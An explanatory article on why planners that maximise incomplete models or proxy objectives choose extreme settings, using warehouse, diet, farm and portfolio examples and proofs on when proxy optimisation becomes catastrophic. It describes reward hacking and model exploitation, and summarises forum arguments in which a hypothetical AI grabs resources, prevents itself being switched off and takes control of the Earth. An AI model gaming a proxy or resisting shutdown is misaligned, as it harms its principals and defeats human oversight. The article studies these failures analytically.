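# AI planners that optimise incomplete world models and proxy objectives

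## What is a planner, and what can its model leave out?

A planner is a system that uses a model to predict the results of possible actions and a score to choose among them. A car's navigation program, for example, predicts the travel times of many routes and offers the quickest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes this kind of search as perhaps the oldest established area of artificial intelligence (AI), with uses including route-finding, robot assembly and transport scheduling.

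Every planner works from an incomplete model of the world. A navigation program stores roads and typical speeds, but nothing about the passenger who gets carsick on bends. Such omissions often do little harm. They become a problem when the planner searches widely for the highest-scoring plan, because that plan may owe its score to something the model omits. Such a plan tends to push a speed, a budget or some other setting towards the edge of its permitted range, harming whatever the model or the score leaves out. AI researchers study this problem under several names, and economists encountered a version of it earlier, in contracts and incentive pay.

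### The parts of a planner

A planner repeatedly proposes candidate actions, uses a model to predict the consequence of each, and ranks them by score. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one family of robot planners this way.

A planner's control variables are the quantities it is free to set, such as a speed, a share of a budget or the angle of a joint. A plan that unfolds over time has many of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of lecture notes, stacks a sequence of T actions, each made of m numbers, into one list of m × T numbers, which the planner chooses all at once. A 50-step plan for a robot arm with seven joints has 350 control variables. An optimisation problem also needs constraints, which are limits on the values these variables may take. The options that satisfy all the constraints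 form the feasible set, and the planner searches only within that set.

A planner's world model predicts what will follow from the planner's actions. An engineer may write it by hand, for example as a formula for travel time, or a program may learn it from data. *World Models* (2026), another survey, lists several properties that distinguish a world model. One is that the forecast depends on the action, so a planner can compare turning left with turning right. A weather forecast lacks this property because it doesn't depend on what its user does. Another is that the model can run many steps forward, with each forecast feeding the next. *World Models* also stresses that a world model is not a perfect simulator, since it has to be simple enough to run and detailed enough to act on. Some omissions are therefore deliberate, and more data will not remove all of them.

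The objective is the rule that turns a predicted outcome into a score. Different fields call it an objective function, reward function or utility function, or a cost function when the sign is reversed. In many robot planners, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step, with later rewards counting for less, plus an estimate of the value beyond the end of the plan (*Physical AI*, 2026). PlaNet, one of the systems in that survey, samples action sequences, keeps the ones with high scores, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats. Other planners compare the predicted outcome with an image of the goal. JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, the two robot models tested in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), turn images into learned codes, and their planners give the best score to the action sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal image.

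*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive, because it predicts what will happen, and the planner normative, because it chooses what to do given those predictions. The same world model can serve many planners with different objectives. Without distinguishing the world model from the objective, it is hard to tell whether a failure began with a wrong prediction, a wrong objective or a poor search.

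### The principal and the proxy objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines the principal as the user, designer or company on whose behalf the system acts. The term comes from economics, law and political science, where a principal delegates authority to an agent whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly or incompletely defined objective in AI as the same problem in another setting.

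The planner receives a proxy objective, a score that stands in for the principal's wishes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the gap between the proxy and those wishes with a service that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure. Measuring engagement quality and diversity takes effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being.

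Designers do make mistakes, but even careful designers can seldom write a complete objective, because some valuable things are hard to measure and engineering effort costs money. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which routinely fail to cover every eventuality. Economists responded by studying how best to write incomplete contracts, and the paper recommends that AI researchers do the same for reward functions. If that is right, a proxy objective will almost certainly omit something, and the useful question is what it omits and how much harm that does.

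### Three kinds of omission

For any option open to the planner, one can write

true value = modelled value + omitted value

Modelled value is the option's score in the planner's model. Omitted value is the worth, to the principal, of every effect that the model or the objective lacks. It may be negative, as with damage, or positive, as with a pretty view on a slow road. True value is the option's worth to the principal with those effects included. The equation holds for every planner because omitted value is defined as the difference between true value and modelled value. If omitted value is the same for all options, the planner still ranks them correctly, however large the omission. Ranking errors come from omitted value that changes as the control variables change.

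Something can go missing in three different places, and a navigation program can serve for all of them.

A consequence may be absent from the world model. The program sends a driver over a farm track because the track is short, and a pothole cracks a wheel. The program's model holds distances and speeds but no road surfaces, so it predicts no damage.

A planner may predict a consequence that its objective leaves out. For example, a different program shows how much fuel each route will burn but ranks the routes only by time. It gives a driver who is short of money the fastest route, even though that route burns more fuel.

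The model can also leave out a limit on what the planner may do. For example, a route-planning program may send a driver through a gate reserved for ambulances because that is the quickest way across town and no rule in the program excludes it. This can happen even if the program predicts the drive perfectly and the driver cares only about time.

*GATS* (2026), which presents a search method for planning agents, uses a common notation for planning problems. A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, the facts that it adds or deletes. A goal is a set of facts that the final state must contain. If an action's effects omit a fact, the planner will not predict that consequence. If the goal omits a fact, the planner may predict it correctly but give it no weight. If the preconditions omit a fact, the planner will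 use the action in situations where it should not.

Each kind of omission needs a different repair. Better data or a better theory can supply a missing prediction, but neither helps the driver whose program already predicts fuel use and ignores it. That program needs a new term in its score, while the ambulance gate case needs a rule. One can represent a missing limit in the equation above by giving every forbidden option an omitted value so negative that no time saved could make up for it. This is often convenient for calculation, but it blurs a distinction that matters to people, between an action with serious drawbacks and one that is forbidden.

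### A warehouse with one control variable

A small invented example makes the quantities concrete. A planner sets the speed x of a fleet of vehicles in a warehouse, anywhere from 0 to 10. The firm that runs the warehouse is the principal. Faster vehicles make more deliveries, and the planner's model values these at 10x. Faster vehicles also wear out sooner and injure more people, and this costs x². The planner's score has no term for it. The units are arbitrary, but they are the same for both quantities, so that

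true value = 10x − x²

Wear and injuries grow with the square of the speed, so each one-unit increase in speed adds more of them than the last, but always adds the same 10 in deliveries. Going from 4 to 5 adds 10 in deliveries and 9 in wear and injuries, a net gain of 1. Going from 5 to 6 adds 10 in deliveries and 11 in wear and injuries, a net loss of 1. Rewriting the formula as 25 − (x − 5)² shows that true value peaks at exactly x = 5, where it is 25, and falls by the square of the distance from 5 in either direction.

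| Speed x | Modelled value (10x) | Omitted value (−x²) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | −4 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | −16 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | −25 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 | −36 | 24 |
| 8 | 80 | −64 | 16 |

The score 10x is not enough to tell whether the omission is in the world model or the objective. The world model may predict only deliveries, or it may also predict every worn axle and every injury while the objective counts only deliveries. The planner ranks the speeds identically in both cases, and the firm bears the same cost.

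Researchers nevertheless have separate names for the two. Model exploitation means choosing plans that score well because the world model is wrong about them. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by comparing two models of how the world changes under the same reward function, and reward hacking by comparing two reward functions in the same world. In both cases the symptom is a value inversion, the paper's term for a pair of options that the two models or reward functions rank in opposite orders. The warehouse has many such pairs. For example, a speed of 6 scores higher than a speed of 5 in the planner's model, by 60 to 50, but its true score is lower, at 24 against 25.

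### Russell's statement of the problem

The best-known general form of the claim dates from November 2014. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had argued on the website Edge.org that fear of machines taking over was a quasi-religious mythology laid on top of useful techniques. In the discussion of that essay, Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the danger in mathematical terms. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them and k is smaller than n, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He likened this to the tales of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

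In the warehouse example, we can take n as 2, for deliveries and damage, and k as 1, since the score depends only on deliveries. The planner sets the speed, which determines both, so it can't adjust damage separately. Damage can then become extreme because the score doesn't penalise it. Russell makes explicit in his 2022 essay that the machine need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen. A highly competent system and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are enough.

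The word "often" matters in Russell's sentence, because the effect depends on the objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), objects that the sentence's truth is "not immediately obvious". In the post's example, an AI system that makes widgets can choose among several policies. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones yield 15, and taking over the world yields an astronomical number. Taking over the world scores best if the objective is to make as many widgets as possible. But efficient production already achieves an objective of exactly 15 widgets, so the other variables don't need to move far from their usual values.

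The post then takes back part of this reassurance. Suppose that output w varies at random and the score is −(w − 15)², so that any miss counts against the planner. The expected score works out as

−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)²

An average of 15 removes only the second term. The planner can still gain by reducing the variance, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers, and a variance close to zero is also an unusual value. This thought experiment shows that a modest target doesn't guarantee modest plans, but it isn't based on measurements, and the size of the effect would depend on how large the random disturbances are and how much of the world the planner can influence.

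People who plan with incomplete models usually compensate in two ways. They add estimates, based on someone's judgement, for the effects the model omits, or they stop maximising and compare a menu of options before choosing one.

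## Why does maximising an incomplete model give extreme settings?

The warehouse planner gives a speed x a score of 10x and can choose any speed from 0 to 10. The score rises with speed, so the planner chooses x = 10, where the modelled value is 100. Wear and injuries, which the model omits, reduce the value by 100 at that speed, so the true value is 0, the same as if the vehicles were parked.

A planner with the full formula would choose x = 5, where true value peaks. The incomplete model omits damage, the only term that counts against higher speed, so a planner using it chooses the highest speed allowed. That limit may depend only on what the motors can do. A limit of 5 would give the best speed by luck, but a limit of 20 would give a true value of −200.

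### Why linear models have their best plans at corners

The same thing happens with many control variables. Suppose the score is linear, so each unit of a variable adds a fixed amount, and the constraints are linear too. The feasible set is then a flat-sided shape, such as a polygon when there are two variables. If the shape is bounded, at least one of its corners, or vertices, has the highest score. Any point in the shape is a weighted average of the corners, and because the score is linear, the point's score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so some corner scores at least as high as the point.

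Corners also use few activities. Suppose a planner chooses the amounts of n activities, subject to m resource limits and the requirement that no amount is negative. A corner is a point where n of these constraints hold exactly. At most m of them are resource limits, so at least n − m activities must be zero. A farm model with 20 crops and limits only on land and water therefore has a best plan with no more than two crops.

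In *The Diet Problem* (1990), the mathematician George Dantzig recalls asking a computer in the early 1950s to design him a slimming diet from more than 500 foods. The diet had to stay under 1,500 calories a day and maximise the weight of the food minus its water content, his proxy for feeling full. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. The nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt because, his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

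Dantzig capped the bouillon cubes at three a day. The program then prescribed two pounds of bran, and after he capped the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Each cap stopped one excess, but the program could still prescribe too much of another food. The vinegar came from a wrong figure in the model and the bouillon from a missing limit, but both scored well on the program's objective.

### Curvature can keep a plan away from the corners

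Farm economists face a milder version of the problem Dantzig had. Howitt (1991), in *Positive Mathematical Programming*, describes linear farm models that "overspecialise", recommending fewer crops than farmers grow. Modellers often add limits that hold each crop near its observed acreage. These limits make the model match the base year, but they also restrict what it can predict when a policy changes.

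In Howitt's illustration, farmers plant three acres of wheat and two of oats, although wheat is more profitable on average. A linear model would plant wheat on all five acres. Howitt attributes the difference to the cost of growing wheat, which rises as the crop spreads to less suitable soil or strains the farm's machinery and management. He therefore adds a cost that grows with the square of the wheat acreage.

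For example, suppose oats earn 80 an acre and wheat earns an average of 100 an acre on the three acres observed. Let the total profit from x acres of wheat be 120x − (20/3)x². At three acres this is 300, which keeps the average at 100, but the profit from planting a little more wheat has fallen to 80 an acre, the same as for oats. Converting more land to wheat would not raise total profit, so the planner plants three acres of wheat and two of oats without any special limit.

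Curvature also changes how the plan responds to prices. In the linear version, the planner keeps every acre in wheat until the profit on oats passes 100, then switches all five acres at once. Howitt (1995) reports in *Positive Mathematical Programming* that the nonlinear models respond smoothly.

Such a plan is called an interior solution because it lies away from the limits. It can still be wrong if the model omits something that matters. If congestion in the aisles made fast vehicles less productive, a warehouse model that included congestion might choose a speed below 10, but it would still give injuries no weight. Some kinds of curvature also push plans towards the limits, as a linear score does. Economies of scale have this effect because they make each extra unit more valuable than the last.

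### Switching between limits

A plan that unfolds over time has a control setting for every moment. Suppose that raising the control slightly at time t changes the plan's total score at a rate σ(t) that does not depend on the control's level at that moment. The best plan then holds the control at its upper limit whenever σ(t) is positive and at its lower limit whenever σ(t) is negative. When the sign changes, the control jumps from one limit to the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

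For example, a warehouse vehicle might have to travel 100 metres as quickly as possible, starting and ending at a standstill. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. The fastest plan is to accelerate fully for 10 seconds, then brake fully for 10 seconds. The score measures only travel time, so it does not penalise this plan even if the abrupt switch to braking topples the load.

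A large enough penalty on the square of the acceleration removes the jump, so the acceleration falls steadily from a positive value at the start to a negative one at the end. Even without such a penalty, σ(t) can be zero for a while. During that time the rule doesn't determine the control, which may take an intermediate value. A speed limit of 5 metres per second would also add a period of zero acceleration, but the speed during it would be the highest allowed.

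### A portfolio of two similar assets

A curved score can also produce extreme settings if it curves too weakly in some direction. Mean–variance optimisation, a standard method of choosing investments, scores a portfolio by its expected return minus a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the return fluctuates. Variance grows with the square of the amounts held, so the score has curvature. Pedersen, Babu and Levine (2021), in *Enhanced Portfolio Optimization*, give the best holdings as

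x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹s

Here s lists the assets' expected excess returns (their returns above a risk-free rate), Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. For two assets with equal volatility, the holdings are proportional to

asset 1: s₁ − ρs₂

asset 2: s₂ − ρs₁

where ρ is the correlation between them. Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns, and in this example it is 20% for both. The weights below express the holdings as shares of the total.

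| Expected excess returns | Correlation | Weight of asset 1 | Weight of asset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| 5% and 5.5% | 0.95 | −43% | 143% |
| 5% and 6% | 0.95 | −127% | 227% |
| 5% and 6% | 0.5 | 36% | 64% |

A negative weight is a short position, in which the investor borrows an asset and sells it. With a correlation of 0.95, one extra percentage point of expected return turns an even split into a short position larger than the investor's capital, but with a correlation of 0.5 it barely changes the weights.

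The portfolio can be treated as two positions, one in the average of the assets and one in the difference between them. The average has an expected return of 5.5% and a variance of 0.039. The difference, which means buying asset 2 and shorting asset 1, returns only 1%, but its variance is 0.004 because the assets nearly always move together. The two positions are uncorrelated, so the best size for each is proportional to its return divided by its variance. That gives 1.41 for the average and 2.5 for the difference, which makes the difference position 1.77 times as large. The optimiser therefore moves each asset 177 percentage points away from 50%.

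*Correlation and Hedging* (Gundersen, 2023) plots the same effect for two assets with expected returns of 1 and 0.1, each with a volatility of 1. When the correlation is negative, the optimiser buys both. When the correlation is positive (above 0.1, by the formula), it buys the higher-return asset and shorts the other as a hedge.

These positions are sensible if the inputs are exactly right. In the example with returns of 5% and 6%, the optimiser's portfolio has an expected return of 7.3% and a volatility of 22.7%. If both assets actually return 5.5%, the portfolio earns 5.5%, the same as an even split, but its volatility is 22.7% instead of 19.7%. If the forecaster had the two returns the wrong way round, the portfolio earns only 3.7%.

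In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) identified the major problem with portfolio optimisation as "its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". The optimiser puts too much money into assets whose returns have been overestimated. Michaud warned that an unconstrained optimiser could do worse than giving every asset an equal weight, though he still thought optimisation was better than many ad hoc methods.

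Pedersen and colleagues traced the problem to combinations of assets that, like the difference position above, appear to have very little risk. They examined 55 equity, bond, commodity and currency investments from 1985 to 2018. For the combinations with the lowest estimated risk, the estimates put risk slightly too low and returns too high, and the standard optimiser gave them large weights. Their remedy is to reduce all the correlations before optimising, and a 75% reduction worked well in several of their applications. In the two-asset example, that would lower the correlation from 0.95 to about 0.24 and change the weights to 43% and 57%.

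Other researchers think critics exaggerate the damage. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a practitioner's guide to asset allocation, accepts that optimisers favour overestimated assets but argues that optimisation is reasonably robust in most cases. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting, and blamed contrary results on return forecasts drawn from short samples. But when Michaud (2019) simulated Kritzman's own eight-country example, in a comment on an earlier Kritzman paper, the optimised portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility) of 30%, against 35% for equal weighting. In a second example, with four very different assets, the two approaches performed about equally. Michaud runs a firm that licenses a competing method, so independent tests would be useful.

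The dispute is mostly about how often large errors occur and how much harm they do. Neither side's evidence changes the fact that, when assets are close substitutes, a small error in expected returns can change the portfolio weights a lot.

Grauer (2009), in *Extreme mean-variance solutions*, attributes extreme weights more to missing constraints than to estimation error, since many models require only that the weights add up to the investor's budget. In the two-asset example, a ban on short positions would change the weights from −127% and 227% to 0% and 100%. This is still a corner solution, but a much safer one. If the forecaster had swapped the two returns, the investor would earn 5% with the ban instead of 3.7% without it.

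*Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization* (Michaud and Michaud, 2007) shows that optimised portfolios can still be concentrated when short positions are banned. The portfolios could include any of 20 large American stocks, but none in the higher-risk half of the range held more than seven, and the one with the highest expected return held only one. The counting rule for corners predicts the single-stock portfolio, because maximising expected return is a linear problem and the budget is its only resource limit.

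### Omission alone does not push a variable to an extreme

Russell's claim concerns variables that the objective leaves out, but omission alone doesn't make a variable extreme. Suppose the warehouse planner also chooses a radio station for the break room, and the choice affects nothing in its model. Every station gets the same score, so the choice depends on an arbitrary detail, such as the program's starting value or the order in which it lists the stations. The planner may choose a station the workers hate, but it has no reason to prefer an extreme choice.

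The planner pushes an omitted variable to an extreme because that variable is connected to something in the score. Suppose the planner divides 10 units of electricity between the vehicles and the break-room heaters, and each unit given to the vehicles allows more deliveries. Any electricity used for heating then means fewer deliveries, so the planner turns the heaters off. Other variables change as by-products. For example, noise rises with speed, even though the planner never sets it directly.

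Russell's "often" is therefore reasonable where the planner has a lot to allocate, because many activities draw on the same money, time, energy and space. It would be too strong for a planner with a narrow task and few shared resources. A designer can check for this danger by asking whether an omitted variable uses up, or changes along with, something the score rewards.

### Why a steady target can also demand extreme means

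Asking the widget planner for a moderate amount may not prevent extreme settings, because it could still gain by making its output less variable. This applies to any score that peaks at the target, not just the squared penalty in that example. Such a score is lower on both sides of the target, so random variation around the target lowers the expected score.

In a warehouse version of this problem, suppose the planner must make exactly 50 deliveries a day, and its score falls by the square of any miss. It already averages 50, but breakdowns make the daily number vary. With s spare vehicles, the variance is 16/(1 + s), and the planner may buy up to 20 spares. Three spares reduce the variance from 16 to 4, and 20 reduce it to about 0.76. Each extra spare reduces the variance by less than the one before, but the score leaves out what spares cost, so the planner chooses the corner solution and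 buys all 20.

Diminishing returns alone therefore don't produce moderation, because the planner also needs a reason to stop. If the score subtracted 1 for each spare vehicle, the planner would buy three. Even a penalty of 0.04 would rule out the twentieth, which reduces the variance by less than 0.04. The argument shows that the planner is pushed towards extreme settings, but a small penalty may be enough to outweigh a weak push.

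The score could instead give full marks for any number of deliveries from 45 to 55. The planner would then gain nothing by reducing variation within that range, but it would still gain by preventing the rare days that fall outside it. If the score didn't penalise extra spares, the planner might keep buying them for very small improvements in reliability.

### Would uncertainty make a capable planner cautious?

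A planner that accounts for possible errors in its model might avoid drastic actions. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities across a wide range of tasks), uses this idea to dispute Russell's claim. It argues that extreme settings are likely only when a planner knows its environment perfectly. On this view, a system maximising paperclips would have to consider unknown physics, hostile rivals and dangers it had not imagined. It would therefore concentrate on learning and self-preservation at first, and avoid irreversible steps.

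The post's author takes only limited comfort from this and doubts that such caution would make human survival more likely. The system might store human DNA and then treat killing everyone as reversible. The author also expects full-scale paperclip production to come eventually.

Several readers replied that caution could require drastic action. A system designed to learn about distant threats might need a large share of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope, and it would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off in the meantime. Complete control of the Earth might count as modest for a system that plans on a cosmic scale, and the system could take control without killing anyone. Another reader objected that cautious systems would lose to reckless ones.

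The most mathematical objection was that the post never addressed the claim from optimisation theory, or asked whether the search for information might itself become extreme. The author accepted this and offered a fuller argument. Classical optimisation assumes that one can set a variable to any value, whatever values it had before. In the real world some changes are permanent, so a capable planner should learn from a few safe trials and keep its options open. The author suspected that irreversible states are more common at extreme values, but called this part "handwavy" and knew of no literature on it.

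Irreversibility gives a planner a reason to wait, at least while it has something to learn. But a dislike of risk need not lead to moderate settings. In the portfolio example, an optimiser that penalises variance may take a huge short position as a hedge. Caution also protects only what the objective counts. If the warehouse planner were unsure how many deliveries its vehicles could make at top speed, it might test lower speeds first. Once it had confirmed that faster vehicles made more deliveries, it would choose 10, however uncertain it was about injuries, because its score doesn't count them.

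## When does optimising an incomplete objective do serious harm?

Whether the warehouse planner does harm depends on the speed limit and on how much value the firm was getting before. Suppose the vehicles used to run at a speed of 2, which was worth 16 to the firm. With a limit of 7, the planner chooses 7 and achieves a true value of 21, which is 4 less than the best speed would give but 5 more than before. With a limit of 10, the true value is 0, and the firm would have done better to leave the vehicles at 2.

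*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) names these two comparisons. Ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option that scores best on the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true value of the present state of affairs minus the true value of that same proxy-best option. With a limit of 7, the ideal loss is 4 and the actual loss is −5, a gain over the present. With a limit of 10, the losses are 25 and 16. An extreme setting can therefore be worse than the best option without being a disaster. A disaster requires a large actual loss, which depends on how far the omitted effects can worsen and on what the planner gains by letting them worsen.

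### Attributes that compete for resources

To study this question, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of L numbers. Each number measures an attribute that the principal cares about, such as revenue or community well-being, and more of any attribute is better. Each attribute has a lower bound. Resources are finite, so a cost function that rises with every attribute limits which states are feasible. The proxy rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the rest. The planner can take any route through feasible states towards the highest proxy score.

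Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its bound. The planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy score would rise, because it includes the gain but not the loss. The process therefore hadn't reached the highest score, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

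The argument depends on a shared resource, so it doesn't apply to the break-room radio. The proof doesn't use the principal's own utility function, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that measures something the principal doesn't value at all, such as a count of published papers used as a stand-in for good research.

Theorem 1 doesn't prove that the final state is bad, because the principal may care little about the omitted attributes or find their lower bounds tolerable.

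### When losses outgrow gains

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u to the principal must be compact when the attributes' lower bounds are ignored. Compact here means closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that violates the resource constraint or is worth less than u. The lower bound of some omitted attribute must also be sufficiently low. If both conditions hold, pushing any incomplete proxy towards its maximum eventually brings true utility down to u or less.

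Compactness ensures that one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them, and that the omitted attribute never falls below a certain level in any of them. If the attribute's lower bound is beneath that level, the planner can always reduce the attribute a little further and beat that score. The proxy's maximum must then be at a state worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness a planner can push at least one incomplete proxy to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

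For example, suppose there are four attributes and the principal's utility is their sum. Holding an attribute at level s costs exp(s), and the total cost may not exceed 4. Each extra unit of an attribute then costs about 2.7 times as much as the one before. The best state has all four attributes at 0, for a utility of 0. (The average of the four exponentials is at least the exponential of the average attribute, so the average attribute cannot exceed 0.)

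If the proxy is the sum of only two of the attributes, the planner pushes the other two down to their lower bound b. It divides the remaining resources equally between the two in the proxy, which raises each to ln(2 − exp(b)).

| Lower bound b | Each included attribute | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| −2 | 0.62 | 1.25 | −2.75 |
| −5 | 0.69 | 1.38 | −8.62 |
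| −10 | 0.69 | 1.39 | −18.61 |

Proxy utility cannot rise by more than 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, however low the bound is. Lowering the bound from −5 to −10 raises proxy utility by less than 0.01 and reduces the principal's utility by about 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the utility that an attribute yields per unit of resource. Sensitivity here equals exp(−s), so the planner is moving resources from omitted attributes at −5, where a unit yields about 148, to included attributes at 0.69, where it yields about 0.5.

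The harm disappears with a linear cost function. Suppose an attribute at level s uses s units of resources instead of exp(s), and the total may not exceed 0. With a bound of −5, the planner again pushes two attributes to −5, but this frees enough resources to raise the other two by 10 in total, so true utility stays at 0. The settings are just as extreme, but the principal loses nothing because lowering an omitted attribute by one unit always frees enough resources to raise an included one by one unit. Compactness fails here because the planner can keep trading at that rate without limit.

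Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is the recommendation service, with the sum of the squared attributes limited to 100. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. But an attribute's square rises with the attribute only when the attribute is positive, so this example only partly meets the theorem's assumptions, while the exponential cost meets them for all attribute values.

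### Objections to the compactness condition

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail.

Compactness is too weak a condition to show that optimising the proxy does serious harm, because the lower bounds can limit the principal's loss. Suppose all four attributes start at −0.5, for a utility of −2. With a lower bound of −1, maximising the proxy raises utility to −1.02. With a lower bound of −5, it lowers utility to −8.62. Compactness holds in both cases.

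The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If utility could never fall below −10, the affordable states worth at least −10 would be all the affordable states, and that set has no lower limit. A proxy could still drive utility close to the floor. This objection does little to weaken Theorem 2, which concludes that harm has no limit, because a floor rules out unlimited harm by definition. But it does count against using compactness as a general test for harmful proxies.

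Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that is best for the principal, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. Suppose the starting utility is −2. If the minimum is −5, any state with an omitted attribute at its minimum is worth at most −4.14, so Actual Balance holds. If the minimum is −1, such states can be worth as much as −0.43, so Actual Balance fails.

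Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because Theorem 1 already puts the omitted attributes at their minimum. Its practical advantage is that it needs only a ranking of states, not a numerical utility, and a designer can ask of each unmeasured attribute whether its complete loss would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they got in return.

Neth concludes more broadly that procedures which choose by maximising a function of outcomes are often self-defeating in the long run. Decision theory advises people to maximise a utility function, but a function that includes everything they value is too complicated to write down. They can use a narrower one, though maximising it eventually does harm if the balance conditions hold. Having preferences that satisfy the axioms of decision theory is not enough either, because an AI system could satisfy them all and still kill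 everyone. Neth applies the conclusion to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

The inference is weaker for cost-benefit analysis than for a powerful optimiser. As Neth acknowledges, the theorems describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. An official who compares five road schemes may stop long before the proxy turns harmful. Neth also allows that proxies can help in the short run, and that measuring true utility may cost more than it saves. In the warehouse with a limit of 10, the firm should pay up to 25 to find out about wear and injuries, but it won't know that figure until it has measured them.

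### Proxies that include every attribute

The model covers proxies that leave attributes out. Neth notes that a proxy can also include every attribute and still be simpler than the true objective, for example by adding two attributes with equal weight when one matters more. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

They imagine researchers who train an AI system, check that its values resemble human values, and then let it optimise the world. They define an optimiser as something that starts with some probability on every state and, as its power grows, concentrates that probability on the states the system scores highest. The system's value function is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up at η or below for every optimiser and all starting probabilities. It is simply called catastrophic if η is the lowest human value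 of any state. The warehouse score 10x is catastrophic when the limit is 10, because a speed of 10 is the worst outcome for the firm.

Cross and colleagues call a score a tradeoff proxy if it rises with every attribute people value but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate. A feasible state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when people value some efficient state at η or less. In one of their examples, a restaurant system gives weight to both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices all satisfaction to serve more meals.

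In the four-attribute example with a bound of −5, the worst efficient state has three attributes at −5 and one at 1.38, for a utility of −13.6. Some proxy that includes all four attributes therefore does more harm than the proxy that omits two. But it has to be an odd one. If the proxy is a weighted sum, a moderate error in the weights does moderate harm:

| Weights on the four attributes | First two attributes | Last two attributes | True utility |
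|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.29 | −0.41 | −0.24 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 0.60 | −1.70 | −2.21 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | −5 | −8.62 |

Halving the weight on two attributes lowers the principal's utility by 0.24, whereas omitting them lowers it by 8.62. The planner here eventually stops taking from even a badly underweighted attribute, because taking more would lower its own objective overall.

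### One wrong score can be enough

Cross and colleagues also consider tests that compare the system's values with human values state by state. Suppose there are finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the system's values may be wrong for at most a fraction β of them.

Theorem 4.1 applies when people value some states more than others and give no state a perfect value of 1. Some catastrophic proxy then passes the test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is enough to allow one error. One such proxy matches the human values except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. That state then has the highest score, so every optimiser ends up there.

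A proxy must contain more errors to be catastrophic when some states are perfect, meaning that they have a human value of 1. By Theorem 4.2, if people also assign at least three different values, the proxy must misjudge all the perfect states and at least one more. Suppose the warehouse planner chooses among the 11 whole-number speeds from 0 to 10, and the firm regards 5 as perfect. Raising the score of 10 to 1 only creates a tie, and some optimisers would still choose 5. The proxy must also lower the score of 5, so it must misjudge two of the 11 speeds.

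An example of the finite case is two trains approaching a junction with two switches. The switches have four configurations, and the trains crash in one of them. A test that tolerates one error in four could pass a system that ranks the crash highest. With 20 switches there are more than a million configurations, so the test would have to tolerate less than one error in a million to rule this out.

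In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. By Theorem 5.1, such a proxy exists however small the researchers make the permitted error and the fraction of states allowed to exceed it, as long as both are above zero. One can construct it by adding a spike to the human value function at its lowest point and making the spike narrow enough for the proxy to pass.

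### How much a designer would have to specify

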